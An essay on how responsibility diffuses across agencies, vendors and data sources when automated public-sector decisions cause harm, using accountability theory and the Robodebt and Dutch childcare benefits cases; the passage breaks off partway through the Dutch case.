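# Diffused Responsibility Across Agencies, Vendors and Data Sources When Automated Systems Cause Harm

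## What responsibility means when many organisations shape one decision

Responsibility is diffused when so many parties contribute to a harm that none of them has to answer for it. The problem is older than computers, but it has grown more pressing because governments now use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes the state money and whom the police arrest. These decisions rarely involve only one organisation. One supplies the data, another builds the program, and a third sets the rule and acts on the output. When the result is wrong, each can blame the others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a stakeholder analysis of AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. Wrongful decisions of this kind have led to inquiries and lawsuits in several countries.

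### One benefit decision from end to end

The following case is fictional and simpler than a real one would be. A care worker receives a monthly benefit that tops up her low wages. A payroll clerk at her firm mistypes one digit of an identity number. This adds a colleague's pay to the care worker's tax record.

The tax office is the data source, the organisation whose records feed the decision. It controls how its staff enter, check and correct those records. The mistake is minor for collecting tax, because it will come to light when the year's accounts close. The office sends a copy of its file to the benefits agency once a month and cannot see what happens to the copy after that.

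A software company, the vendor, wrote the program that compares the tax file with the agency's list of claimants. Comparing two sets of records about the same people to find discrepancies is called data matching. The vendor decides how closely two entries must agree before the program treats them as one person, and how large a difference in income triggers an alert. Its engineers work from sample files, do not know how often tax records are wrong in the middle of a year, and never hear from claimants.

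The benefits agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and in whose name the system acts. It wrote the rule that stops a payment when recorded income passes the limit. Its managers see monthly totals of alerts and money saved, but have never looked at the matching code. The frontline worker, here a caseworker, sees a name, the words "income above limit" and a button. He could ring the claimant, but he has forty more files to clear that day and no access to the tax record behind the alert, so he presses the button and the claimant misses her rent.

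Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that an organisation deploying an AI system often needs to know how its suppliers built it in order to meet its own legal duties. The organisation also needs a way to report faults to whichever supplier can fix them. The agency in this case lacked both the information and a way to report faults.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

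Ask who is responsible for the missed rent, and the answer depends on what the asker means by the word.

Responsibility may mean having caused the harm. A party usually counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without its act. The tax office, the vendor, the agency, the caseworker and even the payroll clerk all meet this test. It rules out almost nobody and doesn't measure how much each party contributed, although formal measures of that do exist. Computing can also blur the link between a person's actions and their results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, because tracing an accident back usually leads in many directions.

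Moral blame requires more. Under the standard criteria, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives in *Designing Responsibility*, people are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The caseworker has forty files and cannot see the record, so he has a fair excuse. The vendor's engineers have a weaker one if they knew that identity numbers often contain errors.

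Legal liability is a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it does not always fall on the party to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the party that steps forward to compensate a victim from the party that steps forward to answer for what it did. Under strict liability, a party owes compensation even if nobody has shown that it behaved badly. Conversely, a vendor that did shoddy work may owe the claimant nothing because its contract is with the agency.

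*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens holds that consequences need not follow but must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Publishing a description of an algorithm is therefore not accountability, because no particular body has to scrutinise it. In the fictional case, the agency answers to the courts and, through its minister, to parliament. The vendor answers to its customer, and the tax office answers to auditors, who will check whether it collected the right tax.

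Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that those who contribute to an outcome should have to answer for it, because penalties that fall on the wrong people give nobody much reason to take care. Responsibility is diffused when those who contributed to an outcome are not the ones who have to answer for it.

### Many hands inside one organisation

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone morally responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described how it arises in the modern state, where many officials contribute to a policy in different ways. Thompson thought the two usual responses distorted the idea of responsibility. Blaming the most senior official allows ministers to "take responsibility" without facing any consequences, while blaming the whole organisation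 treats the filing clerk and the director alike. Thompson proposed continuing to judge individuals and examining their excuses much more closely.

People often excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would have done the same thing, and in a large organisation this is often true because staff are replaceable. Thompson shows that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then no one is responsible. The causal test must therefore be amended to count an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A senior official can be responsible for a slip without having foreseen it, as long as slips of that kind were probable. An agency that matches two very large files ought to expect that some people will get the wrong record, even if no one warned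 it about a particular claimant.

Thompson concedes that even after investigators have rejected every bad excuse, the faults they can pin on individuals may look small beside the damage. The proposed remedy is to name people in advance whose job is to watch over how the organisation works and to change it, so that someone is responsible for a later failure. This adds people, but with clearer duties. It also requires inquiries to say who did what. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and its report recorded that information "was not shared" without naming anyone who had failed to share it. Thompson objects that a reformer reading that sentence cannot tell which post to redesign.

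### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined those barriers for machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

The barrier of "many hands" is the problem Thompson described, applied to engineering. Several teams write separate parts of a program, the program relies on other companies' software, and it runs on hardware that can also fail. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25*, a teaching case, applies Nissenbaum's list of barriers to a computer-controlled radiation machine whose malfunctions injured and killed patients. In such a machine, harm can begin in the code, in the equipment or in the interaction between them.

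The barrier of "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard, for which nobody is at fault. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developers can reply that they always expected some misses, but this does not answer the patient's question of whether someone should have caught this one.

Blaming the computer makes it a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, whose tool for rating criminal defendants' risk showed racial bias. The company argued that different definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible and cited a measure that showed no bias, although somebody had still chosen that measure.

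Ownership without liability is the software industry's practice of claiming strong property rights in a product while using the licence to disclaim any responsibility for what the product does. Suppliers of algorithmic systems have refused independent audits, arguing that their code is a trade secret.

According to the 2022 analysis, machine learning makes each of these barriers harder to overcome. A developer may start from a model that another company has already trained, so the "many hands" behind a system include the people who built that earlier model. Statistical error is a more believable excuse than a bug because some error is built into the method. Changing only the order of the training examples can alter how well a model finds tumours. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can also switch excuses for the same mistake, first calling it a bug and then, if that fails, saying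 the system performs within its expected error rate.

The argument relies on examples, without a count of how often a barrier protected anyone. It also includes evidence that the barriers can be overcome. Computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory outputs as ordinary bugs, but many worked to correct them. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing a harm back through pre-trained components a solvable technical problem.

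### Why a chain of organisations is harder

Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands in a single organisation. It can treat the organisation as one actor, make the chief answer for everybody, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Courts often treat the organisation as the actor because they then don't have to work out which official did what. The first two approaches fail when responsibility is spread across several organisations. The tax office, the vendor and the agency have no common chief, and together they are not a legal body that a claimant could sue.

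*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an algorithmic supply chain as a set of organisations, linked by data flows, that together produce an automated result. The paper contrasts this with older software, which came from one company that might buy in components and assemble them. Now suppliers often run their component on their own machines and sell access to it, so each keeps control of its part while others build on it. The chain can also differ from one use to the next. For example, a company that provides face recognition may become involved only when another company's camera system detects a face and sends it the image. Faults travel along the same data flows, and a customer that notices odd behaviour may be unable to tell where it began.

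Large providers also have more power than their customers. A provider depends little on any one customer, who may be unable to operate without it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers use this power to write contracts that keep control for themselves and leave legal responsibility with customers who cannot inspect or alter what they have bought.

Their most useful term is the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved or what they do. Organisations generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. This undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a system was made and where people use it. The provider doesn't know where the system is used and the customer doesn't know how it was made, so in many cases no party can do the assessment properly. *Regulating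 autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the supplier may not know the risks either. Firms keep some risks secret for commercial reasons, but they fail to notice others that they created, and some risks arise only when two firms' products interact.

The AI industry involves thousands of organisations, though the chain behind any one benefit decision is far shorter. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched public documents for dealings around 36 AI model providers and found about 9,700 organisations.

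A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, takes the argument about the horizon to mean that it may be impossible to say which party, or even which combination of parties, caused a given output. Cobbe and colleagues are more guarded. They allow that a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, and they suggest ways to push the horizon back, such as tracking data flows and requiring providers to find out who their customers are. Their main examples are commercial cloud services, whose customers must accept the standard terms or go without. A government agency that commissions a system knows its vendor and its data source, and can often bargain for the right to inspect. If such an agency says it could not see past the horizon, Thompson's question about negligent ignorance applies.

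### How engineers see their own part

Some of the diffusion begins in how people build software. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and other practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily agreed that AI systems can do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else in the supply chain. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts disclaimed full responsibility for the underlying framework and placed final responsibility with the client who would deploy the service. Another said "I didn't make the gun", comparing his work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels.

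Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing a program into self-contained parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing its insides. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but engineers also learn from it to think that their duty ends at the edge of their own module. The sample is small and came partly through the researchers' contacts, so it cannot show how common the attitude is. The explanation does not assume that engineers act in bad faith. The researchers took the translation engineer's remarks as statements of fact and saw no sign that he was trying to escape blame.

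### Where the blame goes

When nobody accepts the blame for a system's harm, it may still fall on a person who had little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The caseworker in the fictional case is in this position because his name is on the decision. According to an essay on AIhub, the idea is too narrow because such workers also catch most errors before they do any damage, and the AI system gets the credit for being reliable.

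Blame can also vanish into what the writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink, an arrangement that absorbs blame so that a complaint never reaches a person. The claimant has met one if the caseworker tells her that the system decided, his manager says that the system applied the rule, and the committee that wrote the rule has since disbanded. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further, arguing that some arrangements make accountability impossible. A crumple zone and a sink can exist in the same case, as when the agency disciplines the caseworker but keeps the rule that stopped the payment.

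## Robodebt: two Australian departments and borrowed tax data

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services ran it with pay records that the Australian Taxation Office had collected for tax purposes. The Department of Social Services was in charge of benefits policy, and its lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, which it was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". By then, a Royal Commission had reported on it in 2023 and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in March 2026, and the two disagreed about who was at fault.

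### How an annual total became a debt

People on income support told Human Services what they had earned each fortnight, and the law based their payments on those fortnightly earnings. The tax records showed a total for the year. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided each person's annual pay by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, a method called income averaging. It then compared this average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, or did not reply, it demanded that they repay the benefits they would not have been entitled to with the supposed extra income.

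Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13. Under a simplified version of the real rule, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned. She earns nothing while claiming and declares this truthfully, so she receives the full $600 each time. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only $100. The department concludes that it overpaid her by $500 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her for $6,500, although she owes nothing.

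A man who earns $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims the same benefit for the second half and hides his wages really does owe $6,500. His tax record also shows $26,000, and he too has declared nothing, so the department holds identical figures for him and the honest claimant. Only payslips or bank statements could distinguish them. The error can also occur without a lost job. A casual worker who claims all year and earns $1,000 every second fortnight averages $500 a fortnight, and so appears to have hidden $500 in each fortnight without work. Michigan's unemployment agency spread people's earnings over time in a similar way.

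Human Services had used averaging for years, but only after a compliance officer had looked for better evidence and found none. Robodebt dropped the officer's search and required claimants to find the evidence themselves, for periods as far back as 2010–11. According to a draft internal brief from July 2015, which the NACC cites, 60 per cent of people in the pilot had not responded, and the department had raised debts against them from the tax data.

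Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, but the plan called for about 867,000 reviews over three years. The NACC concluded that the department could not have saved the targeted $1.2 billion without automatic averaging. Anyone who understood the budget figures therefore had good reason to know that the scheme would rely on it.

### From a legal warning to Cabinet approval

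Human Services set out the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 and did not list legislation as an obstacle, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. It told Social Services about the plan in October. Social Services asked its lawyers, who pointed out in November that the law based payments on actual fortnightly income. The Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on at the time, but Human Services knew of the objection by February 2015.

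On 12 February it sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, warning that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February and directed the two departments to work on that change. On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on spending, approved a proposal that did not mention averaging or any legal difficulty.

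The NACC's account of the intervening period begins on 26 February, when Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Malisa Golightly, her counterpart at Human Services, that her "bottom line" was no change to how the government calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager under Golightly, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging, but no such revision existed. Withnell had the references to averaging removed from the document and added a sentence stating that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income.

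Those two officials, Kimber and McBride, and several of their colleagues knew by the day of the Cabinet decision that averaging was still in the plan. They had come to accept Human Services' argument that averaging the income of people who did not reply was no different in principle from the old last resort, as long as people had a chance to dispute a debt. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, two Human Services officials who developed the scheme, sincerely believed this. The NACC attributed their belief to ignorance of the law in their branch, whose staff worked from a policy guide and from habit and did not properly involve the department's lawyers.

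The heads of both departments then signed off on the proposal, and ministers took their signatures as a guarantee that officials had settled the legal questions. Other departments also reviewed it. The NACC reasoned that the Department of Finance must have understood the role of averaging, because the savings made no sense without it, yet Finance raised no objection. The ministers on the committee mostly read Finance's summary and seldom the proposal itself. Each of them could cite an earlier signature, but nobody had obtained an independent legal opinion on the plan that Cabinet approved.

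### How the scheme survived 2017

By the end of 2016 journalists, claimants and lawyers were publicly criticising the scheme, and some had suggested it was unlawful. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to fix operational problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against government, opened an inquiry and asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging.

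Social Services now had two pieces of advice. The second, from January 2017, supported averaging as a last resort; the Royal Commission later found that it was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. The department's first draft of a reply to the Ombudsman's office referred to both, but the version it sent on 23 February mentioned only the newer one. The Ombudsman's office asked again, specifically for the earlier advice. On 1 March Social Services said that this advice had concerned a different plan, which Human Services had since adjusted, but Human Services had made no such adjustment.

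In April the Ombudsman, which was supposed to check the two departments, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services resumed it. The misleading reply does not fully explain this mistake. The NACC found a draft appendix from March 2017 in which the Ombudsman's legal team had described the averaging process accurately and correctly concluded that no statute authorised it. Somebody cut the appendix before publication, and the NACC found no explanation for the cut.

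Warnings also came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard claimants' appeals and repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but the government kept using it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions. It also recommended publishing rulings that until then had mattered mainly to the person who appealed.

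Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's operational problems. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, told PwC in about June 2017 not to hand over its nearly finished report, and that the department paid the rest of the fee anyway. When the NACC asked PwC for any record of this instruction, the firm produced eight documents, but none of them mentioned it. The NACC cleared Campbell of corruption.

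The tax office, which supplied the data, and the private debt collectors attracted less attention. None of the people the Royal Commission referred for investigation came from the tax office. The commission recommended that the government take legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the benefits agency, and that the two agencies document every step of their joint matching programmes. Private debt collectors became involved only after Human Services had decided that a debt existed. Collectors who assumed the debt was valid were relying on a process that treated an unanswered letter as proof.

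In 2018 Renee Leon, the new head of Human Services, questioned the scheme's legality with her chief counsel. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, did not advise until September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. Lawyers at Social Services had raised the same problem almost five years earlier.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

According to Beach, the government raised at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them by deducting money from later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to a debt. The Royal Commission called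 the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money it had collected. A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom Human Services had twice pursued for a debt, ended in 2021 with a settlement that added about $112 million in compensation. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

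The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which Prygodicz's lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, $60 million for running the payments and $13.5 million for legal costs. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and awarded $35 million of the compensation to the company that funded the challenge. Claimants can take a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000, depending on whether they lost money to the scheme, or ask for an individual assessment. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that about 125,000 people would share the money. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion.

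The second settlement rests partly on a claim of misfeasance in public office. Claimants must show that an official acted without legal power, knew this or did not care, and knew or did not care that someone was likely to be harmed. The claim concerned the holders of five senior posts, four at Human Services and one at Social Services. Beach thought it would be hard to prove the case against the individuals but "smooth sailing" to hold the Commonwealth, the Australian state, liable for what they did. This is Bovens's approach of treating the organisation as a single actor, and it worked here because both departments belong to the same state. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on what the five officials knew, and the compensation comes from public funds.

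### Six referrals and two findings of corruption

The Royal Commission referred six people to the newly created NACC over their individual conduct, in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC decided in 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the NACC's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner took over the case in April 2025, held 35 days of private hearings and published the results on 11 March 2026.

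| Person | Post at the time | Royal Commission's finding | NACC's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Misled Cabinet in 2015 | Corrupt: misled Social Services |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Corrupt: misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
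| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Helped to mislead Cabinet in 2015; blocked legal advice and the PwC report in 2017 | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled in 2015 | Not corrupt |

Withnell told the Royal Commission that Human Services had dropped averaging. He told the NACC that he had expected it to be used only in rare cases, after a full manual search. His lawyers then argued that there was too little evidence of what he had said at the meeting on 27 February. The NACC rejected all of this. Withnell knew that the savings depended on automatic averaging, and he had edited the July 2015 brief on the debts raised against people who did not reply. If his second account were true,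 Cabinet would have approved a billion-dollar plan with no working method and no valid costings, and he agreed under questioning that this would have been "a gross deception".

The NACC did not find that Withnell meant to mislead Cabinet, because by then Ryman and Britton might have persuaded him that the scheme was legal. It also considered why a senior official with a long career would lie to colleagues. Several witnesses described Golightly as a bully whose subordinates were afraid to contradict her, and Withnell said he was exhausted. The NACC thought Golightly had most likely told him to deal with Wilson's objection and he had come up with the lie himself. It added that an order from her would not have excused him, though the circumstances might lessen his moral blame.

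Wilson believed Withnell's deceptive assurance in 2015 and later discovered that Human Services was averaging after all. She could have disclosed both facts when the Ombudsman investigated. Instead, the NACC found, she supported Human Services' position and tried to mislead the Ombudsman by claiming that the plan had been adjusted. She conceded that she had probably cut the 2014 advice from the first reply, or told someone else to. The NACC rejected other allegations against her, including that she had deceived the Ombudsman's staff at a preliminary meeting in January, which was only about the scope of the investigation.

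The NACC sent neither case to prosecutors. It makes findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can also compel witnesses to answer, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. Withnell made his most damaging admissions under compulsion, so prosecutors could not have used them against him. He admitted that he had always known averaging was part of the plan and that he had rewritten the proposal to hide it.

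In Bovens's terms, Withnell and Wilson had to explain themselves to a forum that could judge them, but the only consequence was a published finding. Both had retired from the public service. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reported that the lack of charges did not surprise Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account the government had taken $11,500 without warning in 2017.

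### A minister with 51 proposals

The two inquiries differ most sharply over Morrison. The minute he signed in February 2015 contained a warning that averaging would need legislation. The proposal he took to Cabinet in March stated that none was needed and did not explain the change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison still understood the plan to involve averaging, and so could not rely on the new document without asking why his department had reversed its view. It concluded, in a passage Beach quotes, that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry".

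The NACC accepted Morrison's evidence that he had not seen a relevant conflict between the minute and the final proposal. Departments often disagreed about a plan early on and resolved their differences as they developed it. The minute only authorised further work, while the final proposal carried the assurance of both department heads. The proposal was one of 51 in the portfolio's budget submission, and the committee was meeting for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Morrison was not a lawyer and, like other ministers, relied on Finance's summary. The NACC blamed the two departments, particularly Social Services, for failing to tell him that the law had to change.

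The Royal Commission thought that if Morrison had asked, Wilson would have told him that averaging was no longer part of the plan. The NACC imagined that the head of Social Services would have asked Wilson, who would have asked Kimber, and the answer would have been that the department now better understood how the plan complied with the law. But this assumes that Wilson would have checked with Kimber. The NACC itself found that for some time after the February meeting, Wilson was apparently the only Social Services official involved who still believed averaging had been dropped. If she had answered from her own knowledge, she and the minister would have discovered that they understood the same proposal in opposite ways. Asking would therefore have had a fair chance of exposing Withnell's lie.

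The inquiries also applied different standards. The Royal Commission relied on the Cabinet Handbook, which makes ministers responsible for the accuracy of their submissions, while the NACC looked for dishonesty or bad faith. The NACC accepted that a minister answers to Cabinet for his department's failures, but held that this did not make Morrison personally at fault. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the report as clearing him of misleading Cabinet and argued that it supported his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging. The NACC did find such a practice, but in cases that an officer had already investigated, and it did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison about it before Cabinet approved the scheme.

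The weakness in the NACC's reasoning is that it gives a minister a better excuse the more proposals he takes on. Morrison also knew more than a busy minister reading about the scheme for the first time, because he had signed a document containing the legal warning less than five weeks earlier.

### Diffusion or concealment

*Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by the regulator APRA, quotes the Royal Commission's preface, which refers to "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". If that fully explained Robodebt, the scheme would be a poor example of diffused responsibility, because a few people would have deceived everyone else. One way to test that explanation is to ask who would have acted differently without the lies.

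In 2015 the answer is probably Wilson. She had insisted on legislation and had the rank to hold up the proposal, but she stopped objecting because of a false assurance. Kimber and McBride heard the same assurance, but they knew the truth by the day of the decision and let the plan go ahead. In 2017 the misleading reply gave the Ombudsman a reason to accept the scheme, even though the Ombudsman's lawyers had worked out that it was unlawful. By then the use of averaging was also widely known, and the scheme still ran for more than two and a half years.

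The concealment would have achieved much less if other people had insisted on a legal answer instead of accepting a colleague's approval. The accountability horizon explains little here, because the two departments dealt with each other directly and Social Services itself held the crucial advice. The averaging also worked as its designers intended, so no bug was to blame. Many of the people involved made an honest mistake about the law, which they could have corrected by asking a competent lawyer.

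The NACC similarly thought that competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation, and that every budget measure of this kind should come with a formal legal opinion. The rules that the Royal Commission recommended, which the government told the NACC it had adopted by February 2026, are less strict. They require officials to state whether a proposal needs a change in the law and to attach any legal advice they have on that point. These rules would have put the 2014 advice before Cabinet, but they do not require a department without legal advice to get any.

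## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: failure across all three branches of the state

The Dutch tax service sought an independent legal opinion in 2009, which no one in Australia did for the plan that became Robodebt. It asked the State Advocate, a lawyer who advises the government, how much childcare benefit it could reclaim from parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare bill. The State Advocate recommended reclaiming part of the money and judging each case separately, but thought reclaiming all of it was also arguable. The service chose to reclaim all of it, and the highest administrative court upheld this until October 2019. By then the policy had driven thousands of families into debt, and officials had wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters.

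### Small errors and full repayment

Parents have been able to claim childcare benefit since 2005. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions and held the budget. The benefits department of the tax service, which belongs to the Ministry of Finance, paid the money out and recovered it. It paid in advance, using parents' estimates, and worked out the final amount later. Until 2011 its computers were so inadequate that it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later.

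Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. Marseille, a professor of law, gave the inquiry the example of a family that receives €10,000 in benefits and cannot account for €100 of its own contribution, a tenth of what it should have paid. The service could have reclaimed a tenth of the benefit, or €1,000, and Marseille was convinced that the courts would have allowed this. Instead, under its "all or nothing" approach, it reclaimed the full €10,000, although the family had already spent the money on childcare. A missing signature could have the same result. The poorest parents received the largest benefits and so faced the largest bills. The House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* records that Michiel van Nispen, who chaired a second inquiry, spoke of letters demanding €125,000 at short notice.

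The law did not explicitly require full recovery, but it gave officials no general power to make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the service had so many payments to handle that it needed to process them mechanically. Members of parliament drafted their own clause but never voted on it.

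### How the tax service chose whom to check

In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used false addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. The tax service responded by checking more claims before paying them, with a risk classification model selecting which ones to check. The self-learning model used past examples of correct and incorrect applications to identify features that tended to go with errors. One of its several dozen indicators was Dutch citizenship, based on the applicant's nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, describes the indicator as a second nationality and adds that the model disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities.

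"Incorrect" applications included honest mistakes as well as fraud, so a high score meant at most that a form probably contained an error. An official then examined the claim by hand and could ask the parents for more documents.

Suspicion could also start with the childcare provider. In 2013 the tax service set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue organisers of large-scale fraud. When the service suspected a childminding agency, it stopped payments to all the agency's customers, sometimes without warning and before looking at any of them individually. It continued this treatment even in the CAF 11 case, in which investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

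Senior tax officials knew that innocent parents would suffer. In 2015 they put this "dilemma" on a list of action points, assuming without supporting figures that 80 per cent of the parents in such groups were in the wrong and 20 per cent were not. They meant to raise it with politicians, but the item stayed on the list for a long time and then disappeared. By Thompson's test they could not plead ignorance, because they expected to harm innocent people and carried on.

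Parents also depended on paperwork they did not control. In 2013 a project proposal at Social Affairs stated that most childminding agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. The ministry planned to drive bad agencies out of business by having the tax service stop the benefits of parents whose records contained errors. The proposal described these parents as "committing fraud". Some providers had advertised free childcare, and parents had not known the rules forbade it.

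Parliament anticipated this problem in November 2010, when it passed a motion asking the government to reclaim the money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp, the minister for Social Affairs, answered that the law required the tax service to pursue the parents, who could sue the agencies themselves.

### A label that followed the family

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a plan based on what they could afford. The plan usually ended after two years, even if the parent still owed money. The service could then deduct the rest from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. It refused this plan if it thought the debt was probably due to malice or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments and could lose a car or a home if they fell behind.

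Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample and found that by current standards the label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases. In those cases, officials had recorded no proper reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents why. One common reason for the label was that a parent had been late in reporting that the childcare had ended. A memo from February 2016 proposed applying the label by default to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The 2020 inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

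Organisations outside the tax service also regarded people with the label as fraudsters, and those people could lose access to debt counselling as a result. The tax service also kept a register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Data Protection Authority, told the second inquiry that a blacklist "filled with all kinds of gossip" had circulated in a government where everyone shared everything, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*. The inquiry's report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), concluded that agencies had made the harm worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores. An agency that received only a score would have had little way to tell how weak the evidence behind it was.

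Some families also lost their children. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at the 2023 hearings, were still fighting in February 2024 to bring their children home from foster care.

### Two ministries and a court

Ministers had several chances to end full recovery. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) at Finance who oversaw the tax service, wanted one group of parents to pay only their missing contributions. That December the Council of State, acting as the highest administrative court, again upheld full recovery. Weekers's officials told him the law now left no alternative, and he gave way.

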